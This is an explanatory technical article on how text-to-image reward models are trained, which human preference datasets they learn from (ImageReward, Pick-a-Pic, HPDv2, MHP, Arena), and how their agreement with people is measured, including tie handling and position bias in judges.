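# Out-of-distribution evaluation of text-to-image reward models against human preferences

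## What does a text-to-image reward model do, and what lies outside its training distribution?

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. It usually starts from random noise, so running the same prompt twice gives two different pictures, and one is often clearly better. A text-to-image reward model takes a prompt and one image and returns a single score. Developers train it to give higher scores to images that people like more, using preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two images made for it, and a record of which image a person chose.

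Before reward models, the best-known automatic measure of image quality was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real photographs. It does not use the prompts, and it cannot score a single image. It can also match human preferences poorly. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a human ranking of six generators on prompts from real users with the usual FID ranking, which is based on captions of everyday photographs. The rank correlation was 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

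The simplest use of a reward model is to compare generators. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) gave 12,000 prompts to 11 generators, scored all 132,000 images and ranked the generators by average score. A reward model can also choose among samples from one generator. In best-of-N selection, the generator produces N images for a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the highest-scoring image is kept. This requires no change to the generator. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) varied both the noise and the wording around the prompt. With human raters, the images their reward model picked had a 71.4% win rate against the generator's ordinary output.

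Reward models also filter training data. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) generate ten images per prompt, pair them, and use the reward model to pick a winner in each pair. For each prompt, they keep only the highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser, and they train the generator on these machine-made preference pairs.

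Finally, a generator can be trained to raise the reward model's score. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning version in which the generator produces images, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring images more likely, with a penalty for straying far from the original generator. Xu and colleagues use a more direct method, passing the gradient of the score back into the generator through one late step of image formation. Wrong scores do more harm here than in other uses because they change what the generator draws, rather than just misleading someone who reads a ranking.

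### From two scores to a probability

A preference pair holds a choice and no number, so training needs a bridge from scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $r(x,c)$ for the score of image $x$ under prompt $c$, $x_w$ for the image the voter chose and $x_l$ for the other one. The predicted probability of that choice is

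$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a wide gap gives a probability close to 0 or 1. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what the voter actually did, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)$$

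If two images generated for the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue wall" score 1.2 and 0.4, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8})$, or about 0.69. The loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$ if the voter chose the first image and $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$ if the voter chose the second. The size of the gradient on each score is proportional to the predicted probability of the outcome that did not happen, so a vote for the second image produces a gradient more than twice as large as a vote for the first (0.69 against 0.31).

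The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Scores therefore have no natural zero, and the raw scores of two reward models can't be compared. For example, a mid-table generator averages around 9 on the scale that Ma and colleagues publish, while an older reward model in the same series gives averages of roughly 0.25.

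Kirstain and colleagues write this loss as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here the voter's choice and the model's prediction. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) does the same. Ma and colleagues show in their supplement that, for a clear choice, this is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss. The KL form has the practical advantage of allowing ties, which Kirstain and colleagues enter as half a vote for each image. In the bicycle example, the loss for a tie would be 0.08, and it would reach zero only if the two scores were equal.

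HPSv3 (Ma et al.) changes the formula slightly. Because voters disagree and sometimes make mistakes, the model outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of one number, and the predicted probability is the average of $\sigma$ over both bell curves. When the spread is wide, a gap of 0.8 between the means gives a prediction closer to 0.5.

### How a prompt and an image become a score

The backbone determines how the scores in the formula are computed. It is a network that other researchers have pretrained on large amounts of images and text, and that the reward model's developers then fine-tune on preference pairs. Most reward models use one of three kinds of backbone.

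CLIP consists of two separate networks. One turns the prompt into a vector, the other turns the image into a vector of the same length, and the score is the inner product of the two, times a learned constant called the temperature:

$$r(x,c) = T \cdot E_{\text{text}}(c) \cdot E_{\text{image}}(x)$$

The temperature matters because the inner products are close together. If $T$ were 100, a gap of 0.01 between two images would become a score difference of 1, which gives a predicted probability of 0.73 that the higher-scoring image is preferred. The reward models PickScore (Kirstain et al.) and HPSv2 (Wu et al.) both start from CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP. Each uses separate networks to encode the prompt and the image and combines them only in the final inner product, so the prompt's wording cannot affect which details the image vector keeps. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie et al., 2026) gives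 this design as one reason why PickScore mainly captures visual appeal and is weaker at judging whether an image follows the prompt in detail.

BLIP combines the text and image earlier. Its text network uses cross-attention to draw on the image features while processing the prompt, so the representation of each word already depends on the image. A small multilayer perceptron (MLP) then turns the combined representation into one number. Xu and colleagues built ImageReward this way after BLIP did better than CLIP in preliminary experiments. The model overfitted quickly, and they got their best results by freezing 70% of the backbone's transformer layers.

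A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. It converts an image into tokens, the units it uses for text, and processes them in one sequence with the prompt. To get a score, developers usually replace the text output with a small head that reads the network's internal state. HPSv3 uses an MLP head on Qwen2-VL-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model of the same type, trained on votes from Arena, a site where users compare images from different generators. Its backbone, Qwen3.6-27B, has 27 billion parameters, and its head is a single linear layer that reads the state of one special token at the end of the input.

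UnifiedReward, from Wang and colleagues, keeps the text output and writes either a score for one image or a statement that one of two images is better. Wang and colleagues train it with the usual language-model cross-entropy loss on the answer, not the Bradley–Terry loss. It is a reward model in a looser sense, because it can rank two images without scoring each one. Su and colleagues also tried an intermediate design. They asked a vision-language model whether this is a good image of the prompt, took the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score, and trained that probability with the Bradley–Terry loss.

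| Reward model | Date | Backbone | Output | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | April 2023 | BLIP | one number from an MLP | Bradley–Terry |
| PickScore | May 2023 | CLIP-H | scaled inner product | Bradley–Terry in KL form, with ties |
| HPSv2 | June 2023 | CLIP-H | scaled inner product | Bradley–Terry in KL form |
| UnifiedReward | March 2025 | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, later also Qwen2.5-VL | written score or ranking | cross-entropy on the answer |
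| HPSv3 | August 2025 | Qwen2-VL-7B | mean and spread from an MLP | Bradley–Terry averaged over the spread |

For HPSv3, the table lists the backbone reported by Ma and colleagues, who trained the model. Su and colleagues and *Arena-T2I Hard* both give it as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model. More recently, *DiT-Reward* (2026) uses an image generator's network as the backbone, on the idea that a network able to draw a scene may already contain what is needed to judge it.

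### Four ways to leave the training distribution

Every reward model is trained on particular images, generated for particular prompts and judged by particular people. A test is out of distribution when its pairs differ in kind from the training data, which can happen in four ways.

The prompts can differ from those the reward model was trained on. Wu and colleagues took many of HPSv2's training prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts from Stable Diffusion users, and used ChatGPT to rewrite each one as a plain sentence. This cut their average length from 25.9 words to 16.7. The prompts in *Arena-T2I Hard* come from Arena users in early 2026, and Ban and colleagues selected them for difficulty. They specify many objects, counts, positions and styles, and average about 430 words, about 25 times the length of a typical rewritten prompt in HPSv2's training set.

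A reward model may have to score images from generators that were not in its training data. Wu and colleagues trained HPSv2 on images from four generators (CogView2, DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion) and some real photographs. They added five more generators, including GLIDE and LAFITE, only to the test set, to see whether the model would generalize. In practice, the more pressing case is a generator that did not exist when the voting took place. *HPSv3++* (2026) examines such a case with Qwen-Image, a recent and more capable generator whose images were not in HPSv3's training data.

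Preference labels can change when different people vote or when the same people are asked a different question. In Pick-a-Pic, the person who votes also wrote the prompt, and Kirstain and colleagues stress that this person has an idea in mind that the prompt may only partly describe. HPSv2 used paid contractors, who had only the prompt to tell them what was wanted. Ma and colleagues told their annotators to weigh fineness of detail, artistry and aesthetics, and not to judge by the match between text and image alone. Suppose a prompt asks for three cats, and one image is beautiful but shows two, while the other is dull but shows three. Annotators told to judge beauty would label this pair the opposite way from annotators told to judge faithfulness to the prompt, and a reward model with one fixed score per image can agree with only one of these labels. *DyCoRM* (2026) addresses this by making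 the criterion an input, so that the ranking can change with the question.

The reward model itself causes the last shift. When a developer trains a generator to raise its score, the generator moves toward whatever scores high, which can include images unlike any that voters compared. Ban, Hsu and colleagues saw some reward models encourage garbled lettering that no prompt had requested, and a drift toward photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. This shift can happen even if the prompts and voters stay the same. Training favours images that the reward model overrates, and if it continues far enough, the result is over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while people like the images less. Best-of-N selection causes a milder form of the same problem, since the highest-scoring of 64 images may be the best one or the one the reward model overrates most.

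Published tests seldom isolate one of these shifts. Scoring the test pairs of HPDv3, the dataset used to train HPSv3, with PickScore changes the prompts, the generators and the voters together. Many of the prompts are captions of real photographs, the generators include FLUX.1-dev and Kolors, and the voters are recruited annotators rather than the people who wrote the prompts.

### Familiar to one model, new to another

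A test is therefore out of distribution only relative to a particular reward model, and identifying such a test requires knowing the model's training data. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues report combining about 652,000 pairs of their own with 250,000 from HPDv2 (the dataset behind HPSv2), 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from the ImageReward dataset and 150,000 choices by users of the commercial generator Midjourney. The three older models in the table below each learned from a single dataset.

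| Source of the test pairs | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward dataset | familiar | new | new | familiar |
| Pick-a-Pic | new | familiar | new | familiar |
| HPDv2 | new | new | familiar | familiar |
| HPDv3 | new | new | new | familiar |

When a paper compares all four models on Pick-a-Pic pairs, two of them have trained on pairs from that dataset. For the other two it is a cross-dataset test, meaning a test on pairs from a dataset the model never trained on. HPSv3 could lead such a comparison because it generalises better or because its training data include 350,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two explanations. UnifiedReward is harder to classify. Its training data include 25,600 pairs from a dataset of about 700,000 votes that Wang and colleagues call the Human Preference Dataset. That size suggests the dataset is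 HPDv2, in which case HPDv2 pairs would not be a cross-dataset test for UnifiedReward either.

The labels "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" are coarse. HPSv2 was not trained on the ImageReward dataset, but that dataset takes its images from Stable Diffusion and its prompts from DiffusionDB, and HPSv2's training data included plenty of both, though with the prompts rewritten. The two datasets differ mostly in prompt wording and annotators. Conversely, even in HPSv2's own benchmark, the HPDv2 test set, five of the nine generators are absent from its training data. HPDv3 likewise has two generators, CogView4 and PixArt-Σ, that appear only in its test set. Pretraining blurs the distinction further, because a backbone may have been trained on long prompts or a certain image style well before it was fine-tuned on preferences.

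What counts as out of distribution also changes as new reward models are trained. In 2025, pairs of Qwen-Image images were out of distribution for HPSv3. The successor model in *HPSv3++* learned from about 200,000 preference pairs made entirely with Qwen-Image, so the same kind of test pair is in distribution for it.

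## How are large sets of human preferences over images collected?

The coverage of a reward model's training data depends on how the team collected its votes, and teams have used very different methods.

Xu and colleagues worked with a professional annotation company whose staff followed a written rulebook. Kirstain and colleagues built Pick-a-Pic, a free site for generating images, and recorded which images its users preferred. Wu and colleagues hired their own contractors for HPDv2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built the Multi-dimensional Human Preference (MHP) dataset, described in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, by having a crowdsourced team judge each pair of images on several criteria. The Arena site's vote dataset has more pairs than those four datasets combined.

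### One vote, from prompt to label

Pick-a-Pic collects preferences most directly, from people generating images on its website. A user signs in with a Gmail or Discord account, agrees to share the session and types a prompt. Kirstain and colleagues give the example "Giant ice cream cone melting and creating a river through a city". The site shows two images, and the user clicks the better one or calls a tie. After a choice, a new image replaces the rejected one and the user compares again, continuing until they change the prompt.

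Each judgement becomes a record with the prompt, both images, an anonymous user number and the result. Kirstain and colleagues then drop records from banned users and records whose prompts contain a phrase from a list of unsafe terms. They draw 1,000 prompts, each by a different user, keep one record per prompt, and split these records evenly between validation and testing. The training set consists of records whose prompts appear in neither of those sets.

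Because the winning image stays on the screen, consecutive records share an image. A user who likes one picture and rejects nine alternatives in a row produces nine preference pairs with the same winner. A reward model can learn less about general taste from these than from nine pairs on nine different prompts. The user has also seen the winning image for longer, which could bias later choices for or against it.

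Hired annotators usually do more work per prompt. For the ImageReward dataset, they first categorized the prompt and flagged anything ambiguous or harmful in it. They then rated each image from 1 to 7 for its match with the prompt, for fidelity (roughly, whether the objects look right) and overall, and ticked boxes for defects such as malformed bodies. Finally, they ranked the images by dragging them into five slots from best to worst. Each slot held at most two images, and images in the same slot counted as tied.

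The ranking then yields preference pairs, since each image is preferred to every image in a lower slot. Four images in four slots give six pairs. Nine images form 36 pairs, but with only five slots at least four of those pairs are ties, which leaves at most 32. Xu and colleagues obtained 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts this way, about 15 per prompt.

Ranking saves labour, but the resulting pairs aren't independent. If an annotator mistakenly ranks the best of four images last, three of the six pairs are reversed. A single ranking also can't contain a cycle, whereas separate votes might show that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

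For MHP, annotators saw two images at a time and scored each from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality, instead of ranking them. On each criterion, the image with the higher score gets 1 point, a tie gives each image 0.5, and the final label averages the points from three annotators. If two annotators prefer the left image and the third scores both equally, the left image gets (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83. The labels on different criteria can disagree. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, with a prompt for two boats on the Grand Canal in Venice, the more attractive image matches the prompt less well.

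| Dataset | Prompts | Images | Voters | Votes per pair | Ties | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion images from DiffusionDB | company annotators with a rulebook | one, checked by an inspector | allowed, but give no pair | 136,892 pairs |
| Pick-a-Pic | written by the voters | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, Stable Diffusion XL variants | volunteers | one | half a vote each | 583,747 training pairs at first, later over 1 million |
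| HPDv2 | DiffusionDB rewritten by ChatGPT, COCO captions | nine generators, COCO photographs | 50 contractors | one in training, ten in the test set | none | 798,090 choices |
| MHP | PromptHero, DiffusionDB, an in-house design platform, GPT-4 | nine generators | 170 crowdsourced annotators | three, on four criteria | half a vote each | 918,315 pairs |
| Arena corpus | written by site users | over 100 generators | site visitors | one | not reported | about 5 million pairs |

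### What the headline numbers count

The last column mixes counts of different things. Wu and colleagues report 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs of images, but the second figure is the number of images. The training set has 107,515 groups of four, and the test set has 300 groups of nine and 100 groups of ten, for a total of 433,760 images. Each training group gives six pairs, so one annotator per group accounts for 645,090 choices. Ten annotators judged each of the 15,300 pairs in the test groups, which adds the other 153,000.

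HPDv2 has 660,390 different pairs, which come from only 111,515 rankings, whereas each Pick-a-Pic record took a separate click. MHP has 918,315 pairs, each judged by three annotators. That gives about 2.75 million judgements per criterion, more than three times the total number of judgements in HPDv2.

Pick-a-Pic's size depends on the version. When Kirstain and colleagues wrote their paper, the site had gathered 968,965 judgements from 6,394 users on 66,798 prompts. Their experiments used a filtered, slightly older copy with 583,747 training pairs from 4,375 users. They also released a second version, which they describe as having more than a million examples. *FestDPO* (2026), which trains generators directly on preference pairs, reports 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts for that version. Ties may explain much of the difference, because this training needs a winner and a loser in every pair.

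### Where the prompts come from

DiffusionDB supplied all of ImageReward's prompts, most of HPDv2's and some of MHP's. The Stable Diffusion users who wrote them had picked up habits from one another. Wu and colleagues found that around 15% of the prompts name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% include "artstation", the name of a site where artists show their work. A generator trained without such terms may not respond to them, so Wu and colleagues consider it unfair to test that generator on these prompts. Some prompts also contradict themselves, for example by asking for a hyper-realistic Renaissance oil painting, which makes it hard for annotators to decide what a faithful image would look like.

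Xu and colleagues kept the users' wording and selected prompts for variety. They split DiffusionDB's 1.8 million prompts into 100 sets, turned every prompt into a vector with a language model, and linked each one to its 150 nearest neighbours. An algorithm then picked prompts one at a time, scoring each by its number of unpicked neighbours, until it had 100 from every set. Of these 10,000 candidates, 8,878 received valid annotations. People and art still account for 65% of the prompts, and only 413 are about animals.

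For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to remove anything unrelated to the main content from the prompts, including lighting, image quality, artists and websites. One original prompt was for a Renaissance oil painting of the goddess Isis in the manner of two named illustrators. The rewritten version was only for a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis. Voters can judge images against the rewritten prompt more easily, but they can no longer penalise an image for being in the wrong style, since the prompt names none. A reward model trained on these votes therefore gets little training on the stylistic requests common in DiffusionDB.

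HPDv2 also leaves out whole subjects. Wu and colleagues removed prompts that an automatic filter rated as unsafe and then any that DALL·E 2's safety checker refused. They acknowledge that DiffusionDB does not cover logos and graphic design, which people judge by different standards. About a quarter of the training prompts are captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photos. These captions widen the range but include descriptions that few people would type into an image generator.

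Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the imbalance between prompt categories by having GPT-4 write more prompts. Annotators sorted 59,396 prompts into seven categories and removed those that were incoherent or badly punctuated, leaving 52,057. Characters made up a quarter of these, and food only 5%. GPT-4 then wrote 14,332 more for the four smallest categories. This made the categories far more even, but GPT-4 wrote about two-thirds of the food prompts, so a reward model learns that category mostly from imitations of user requests.

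Pick-a-Pic's prompts come straight from people who wanted a picture, but Wu and colleagues point out that many are repeated. Prompts that occur more than 50 times account for 34.9% of the examples but only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. A user who keeps clicking on one prompt can easily cause this. Kirstain and colleagues reduced the effect in training by weighting each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt appears. A reward model trained on the unweighted pairs will be shaped heavily by a small set of prompts.

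### Which images people compare

Datasets also differ in how they pair images, which affects what a reward model can learn from them. ImageReward's annotators ranked only Stable Diffusion images, so they mostly compared results from one family of generators. In HPDv2, the two images in a pair always come from different sources. A reward model can then do well partly by recognising the look of a better generator, whatever the prompt was, which it can't do when both images come from the same generator.

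MHP deliberately includes both same-model and cross-model pairs. Each of its main generators produced two to four images per prompt, and 20% of the pairs compare images made by the same model with different settings or random noise. Pick-a-Pic also has same-model pairs, some of which differ in guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the generator follows the prompt. Because the generator was the same within each of these pairs, Kirstain and colleagues could use them to show that users usually preferred a guidance scale of 9 to a scale of 3 in an early version of Stable Diffusion XL.

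A dataset can use many generators but draw its images unevenly from them. MHP lists nine, but 35% of its images come from one, KOLORS, which served designers on an in-house platform. Three others (VQGAN+CLIP, LAFITE and CogView2) contributed 4,000 images in total, all for testing. The five test-only generators in HPDv2 supplied 400 images each.

The more serious limit is the age of the data. Wu and colleagues gathered HPDv2 between March and June 2023, with generators that few people would choose today. Annotators at that time often saw crude flaws. ImageReward's annotators found malformed bodies in about 21% of images, averaged over the prompt categories, and such an error can decide a comparison before anyone looks at lighting or composition. As generators improve, these easy decisions become rarer and voters have to judge finer differences. The older votes contain less information about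 those differences.

HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, was built partly to address this problem. Its roughly 1.17 million comparisons include real photographs and images from newer generators. HPDv2 already had photographs, but they were ordinary snapshots from COCO. Good photographs show voters a level of quality that the dataset's generators may not reach, so the reward model's scale extends above the best generated image. A dataset with good photographs still becomes outdated when new generators appear, as happened with Qwen-Image.

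### Who votes, and on what question

Papers use the word "expert" inconsistently, so it doesn't reliably indicate who the voters were. Xu and colleagues use it for annotators who had studied their rulebook and passed a test, nearly all of them with some college education. Wu and colleagues list their annotators as experts in a comparison table but describe them in the text as average people with no training in art. The human experts Kirstain and colleagues compare with PickScore are their own friends and coworkers.

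The number of annotators varies between datasets, as do their backgrounds. HPDv2 used 50 labellers, who were paid 20 yuan an hour and ranked more than 2,200 groups of images each on average. MHP's 170 annotators each marked about 16,000 pairs. With so few people, one labeller's habits can affect a noticeable share of the data, which Wu and colleagues list as a possible source of bias in HPDv2. Translation is another problem. The HPDv2 guidelines warn labellers that machine translation can garble capitalised names, so at least some of them judged images against a translated prompt.

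Pick-a-Pic's thousands of voters selected themselves. Kirstain and colleagues advertised on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, so the users were people who spent time there and wanted to try an image generator in 2023. An advantage over paid annotators is that these users knew what they wanted from a prompt and didn't have to guess. Wu and colleagues, who know the age, sex and education of their own annotators, object that using anonymous volunteers makes it hard to control quality or study bias.

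That advantage is limited because Wu and colleagues did not record which annotator made each choice in HPDv2, so nobody can check whether, say, older labellers preferred different images. Pick-a-Pic has no information about who its users are, but it does link each user's votes together. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) takes the 631 users with the most pairs, sets aside 50 pairs from each, and uses the rest to learn that person's taste, which would not be possible with HPDv2.

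The instructions given to annotators can matter more than the choice of annotators. If the prompt again asks for three cats, annotators might compare a beautiful image of two cats with a dull image of three. ImageReward's rulebook usually ranks fidelity and harmlessness above the match with the prompt, but it makes an exception for an image that matches clearly better and is only slightly worse in other ways, so the image with three cats probably wins. Under HPDv2's guidelines, the image with two cats wins because annotators choose the more attractive and better-made image even if the other fits the prompt better, and consider the prompt only when the two look about equally good.

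A careful annotator could thus label the same pair in opposite ways for the two datasets. MHP would record both answers, one under aesthetics and one under match with the prompt, though annotators would still have to use personal judgement to reach a compromise for the overall label. On Pick-a-Pic, the answer depends on why the user wanted three cats. When a reward model trained on HPDv2 does badly on ImageReward pairs, some of its errors may therefore be correct by HPDv2's labelling criteria.

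### Checking the voters

All three teams that hired annotators tested them before accepting their work. Wu and colleagues had each candidate rank 300 groups of images, then compared the candidate's top choices with a checker's. They hired 61% of the candidates, including some who had low agreement but could explain their choices. Checkers then reviewed at least 10% of the tasks.

Xu and colleagues were stricter. They rejected anyone who agreed too little with the researchers and with the other annotators, and an inspector checked every annotation and sent invalid ones to someone else. For MHP, Zhang and colleagues began with 210 people and, after a trial round, disqualified 12 whose marks often differed from the majority's. Then 28 inspectors checked a 20% sample of the work, and any pair on which an inspector strongly disagreed with the annotator was labelled again.

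Such checks remove people who click at random, but also people with unusual taste, and the two can look the same from their votes alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly cannot tell whether two annotators differ because of error or different standards. A dataset cleaned this way will show more agreement than the public would, and its labels will lean toward the inspectors' taste. ImageReward's test set goes further. Xu and colleagues drew its 466 prompts from the annotators who agreed best with the researchers, so high accuracy on that set partly measures agreement with the research team.

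Kirstain and colleagues had no rules about which images users should prefer, so they regulated how people used the site. They banned users who made explicit images, opened several copies of the site at once or voted implausibly fast. They also capped each account at 1,000 interactions, raising the limit from time to time, which kept a few enthusiasts from supplying most of the data. They accept that some users probably still voted carelessly, since these measures don't stop someone who does so at a normal speed.

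### Buying a million votes in four days

Rapidata, a company that sells human annotation, competes on speed. By its own account, it collected over 2 million votes on 4,512 images from four generators, and later produced sets of over 1.2 million votes in under 100 hours, or at least 12,000 votes an hour. By comparison, Wu and colleagues took more than eleven weeks to collect HPDv2.

Rapidata says it finds voters through mobile apps, where people can answer a short question instead of watching an advertisement. It says it screens them with questions whose answers it already knows and tracks each person's reliability. It also says the voters come from all over the world and that their make-up resembles that of the world's population. If so, they are a much broader group than HPDv2's 57 contractors or the Reddit and Discord users on Pick-a-Pic. But these are Rapidata's claims about its own product,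 and a spread of countries does not establish that people read the prompt carefully. Someone waiting to get back to a game can quickly say which of two pictures looks nicer, but checking a long English prompt detail by detail is a different task, and screening questions with obvious answers would not reveal who skipped it.

The number of votes per image also differs. Each vote compares two images, so each of the 4,512 images appeared in nearly 900 comparisons on average. An image in HPDv2's training set appeared in three, and one in its test set in 80 or 90. With many votes per image, researchers can estimate precisely how often people prefer it, which is useful for ranking a few generators or measuring how much people disagree. Training a reward model also requires variety, and 4,512 images from four generators can cover at most 1,128 prompts if every generator produces an image for each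 prompt.

### Votes from a public arena

Arena collects votes without paying for each one. Visitors type their own prompts and vote without knowing which generator made which image, so a famous name cannot influence their choice. Arena uses the votes to rank the generators on a public leaderboard.

Ban and colleagues, who work at the company behind the site, describe a corpus of around 5 million votes on more than 100 generators, cast between 16 April 2025 and 7 June 2026. Elsewhere in the paper they give the number of pairs as 5.6 million. The lower figure is about 12,000 votes a day. Developers keep adding generators to the site, so voters in 2026 were comparing images from 2026 models, and the prompts were ones people were writing at the time. A dataset collected in a single campaign can't keep up with new models and prompts in this way.

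Votes are still spread unevenly across pairs of generators. A hundred generators make 4,950 possible pairs, so an equal spread would give each pair about 1,000 votes. But a generator that joined in May 2026 had only weeks to collect votes and could not be compared with any that had already left the site. The voters are again volunteers interested in image generators, as on Pick-a-Pic.

Before training their reward model, Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts, but they do not explain how they identified either. They also do not report the exact question voters saw, what happens to ties, or which countries the voters live in. To select prompts for training an image generator, they used a different filter that excluded requests to edit an existing picture, one-line prompts with too little detail, prompts about obscure names, and anything not in English. These exclusions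 give some idea of what visitors type. Many of the excluded prompts would be normal requests from real users, and it is unclear how many such prompts remain in the 5 million votes.

During training, Ban and colleagues very slightly change the brightness, contrast and colour of each image and add faint noise, so that the reward model does not learn to rely on such low-level traces.

Outsiders can't examine the corpus, because Ban and colleagues announce the release of 1,000 training prompts but not of the votes. This makes it hard to design a test that is certainly new to Arena's reward model. For instance, the prompts in Arena-T2I Hard come from Arena users in early 2026, a period the corpus covers, so the reward model may have trained on votes for some of them.

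## How is agreement with people scored, and how high can a score go?

The usual measure of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the human-preferred image higher. For $N$ pairs with a clear winner,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_w^{(i)},c^{(i)}) > r(x_l^{(i)},c^{(i)})\,\big]$$

The bracket is worth 1 when the inequality inside it holds and 0 when it doesn't, so flipping a coin scores 50% on average.

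Accuracy depends only on which of the two images scores higher. In the bicycle example, where the images scored 1.2 and 0.4, the model gets full credit if the voter chose the first, and it would get the same credit for scores of 5 and 0. Accuracies can therefore be compared between reward models even when their raw scores can't. But accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so a model that always gives the higher-scoring image a 0.51 probability of winning can get the same result as one that always gives it 0.99.

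Papers also differ in how they average scores. Pick-a-Pic's test set has one pair per prompt, so every prompt counts equally. Xu and colleagues have many pairs per prompt and average within each prompt first, so a prompt with nine images doesn't outweigh one with four.

### What to do with ties

A tie has no preferred image, so the formula does not apply. Dropping ties from the test is the simplest solution, but it removes the pairs people found hardest to choose between, and a reward model is not penalized for giving very different scores to two images that people consider equal.

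The alternative is to let the model predict ties. Two scores are hardly ever equal, so this requires a threshold. Kirstain and colleagues count a prediction as a tie when the probabilities for the two images differ by less than $t$. With $t = 0.2$, a prediction is a tie when both probabilities are between 0.4 and 0.6, which means the scores differ by less than about 0.41. The model gets one point for matching the user's answer, half a point if only one of the two answers is a tie, and nothing otherwise. They tune $t$ separately for each model on the validation pairs.

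Under this rule, the baseline is higher than 50%, because a model that calls every pair a tie gets a full point for each real tie and half a point for every other pair. If 13.6% of the test pairs were ties, it would score 0.136 + 0.864/2 = 0.568. Kirstain and colleagues report the same score, 56.8%, for both a random classifier and an aesthetics predictor, so both may have called every pair a tie. PickScore's 70.5% is 13.7 points above this baseline.

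*MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models alongside multimodal judges. These judges are general models that read text and images, and researchers prompt them, without further training, to choose the better image. The labels contain no ties, because one image in each pair has a verifiable fault, such as a missing object. A reward model must score the better image higher by a set margin, or its answer counts as a tie. One accuracy measure counts these ties as errors, and another excludes them.

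Whether ties count as errors can reverse a ranking. On pairs that test how well an image matches the prompt, PickScore scores 58.8% and HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, scores 47.3% when ties count as errors. With ties excluded, HPSv2.1 leads by 70.1% to 64.6%. Judging by the ratio of each model's two scores, about a third of HPSv2.1's answers were ties, compared with about a tenth of PickScore's. Chen and colleagues conclude that PickScore is more confident and HPSv2.1 noisier. That conclusion depends on the margin used to define a tie, because the same margin can be small on one model's scale and large on the other's.

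The difference can be much larger for judges. On the safety pairs, GPT-4o scored 35.3% when ties counted as errors and 100% when ties were excluded. It seems to have chosen one image over the other in only about a third of the pairs, and it was right each time. Someone who wants to filter out harmful images would need both figures.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also includes ties in its labels. Annotators compared two outputs under a written criterion and could call them equal. One evaluation setting drops these ties, and the other makes the model choose between three answers. For reward models that produce scores, the three-way accuracy is the highest that any tie threshold gives. This is more generous than tuning the threshold on separate validation pairs, and a prompted judge has no threshold to tune.

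| Test | Ties in the labels | Ties in the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | kept | half a point if only one side calls a tie |
| MJ-Bench, with ties | none | count as errors |
| MJ-Bench, without ties | none | dropped |
| Omni-RewardBench, with ties | kept | full point if correct, otherwise nothing |
| Omni-RewardBench, without ties | dropped | not allowed |

On the text-to-image pairs in Omni-RewardBench, the benchmark from that paper, including ties lowers HPSv2's accuracy from 73.7% to 63.9%, PickScore's from 69.6% to 60.1%, and UnifiedReward's from 68.9% to 59.7%. All three keep about 87% of their original accuracy, as would happen if about 13% of the pairs were ties and the best threshold identified hardly any of them. If so, a small gap between two scores is a poor sign that people see the images as equal.

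### Showing each pair in both orders

A reward model like PickScore scores each image separately, so their order doesn't matter. A multimodal judge often gets both images in one input and may favour one position. Chen and colleagues tested this by running open-source judges on the same pairs twice, once with the better image in the prioritised position and once with the worse one.

| Judge | Better image prioritised | Worse image prioritised | Average |
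|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 31.1% | 73.0% | 52.1% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 75.8% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Idefics2-8B | 32.6% | 32.6% | 32.6% |

The first column alone would make InternVL look like a good judge and Qwen-VL-Chat like a terrible one, and the second column alone would do the reverse. A judge that always picks the same position gets 100% in one order and 0% in the other, so averaging over both orders removes the advantage of doing so.

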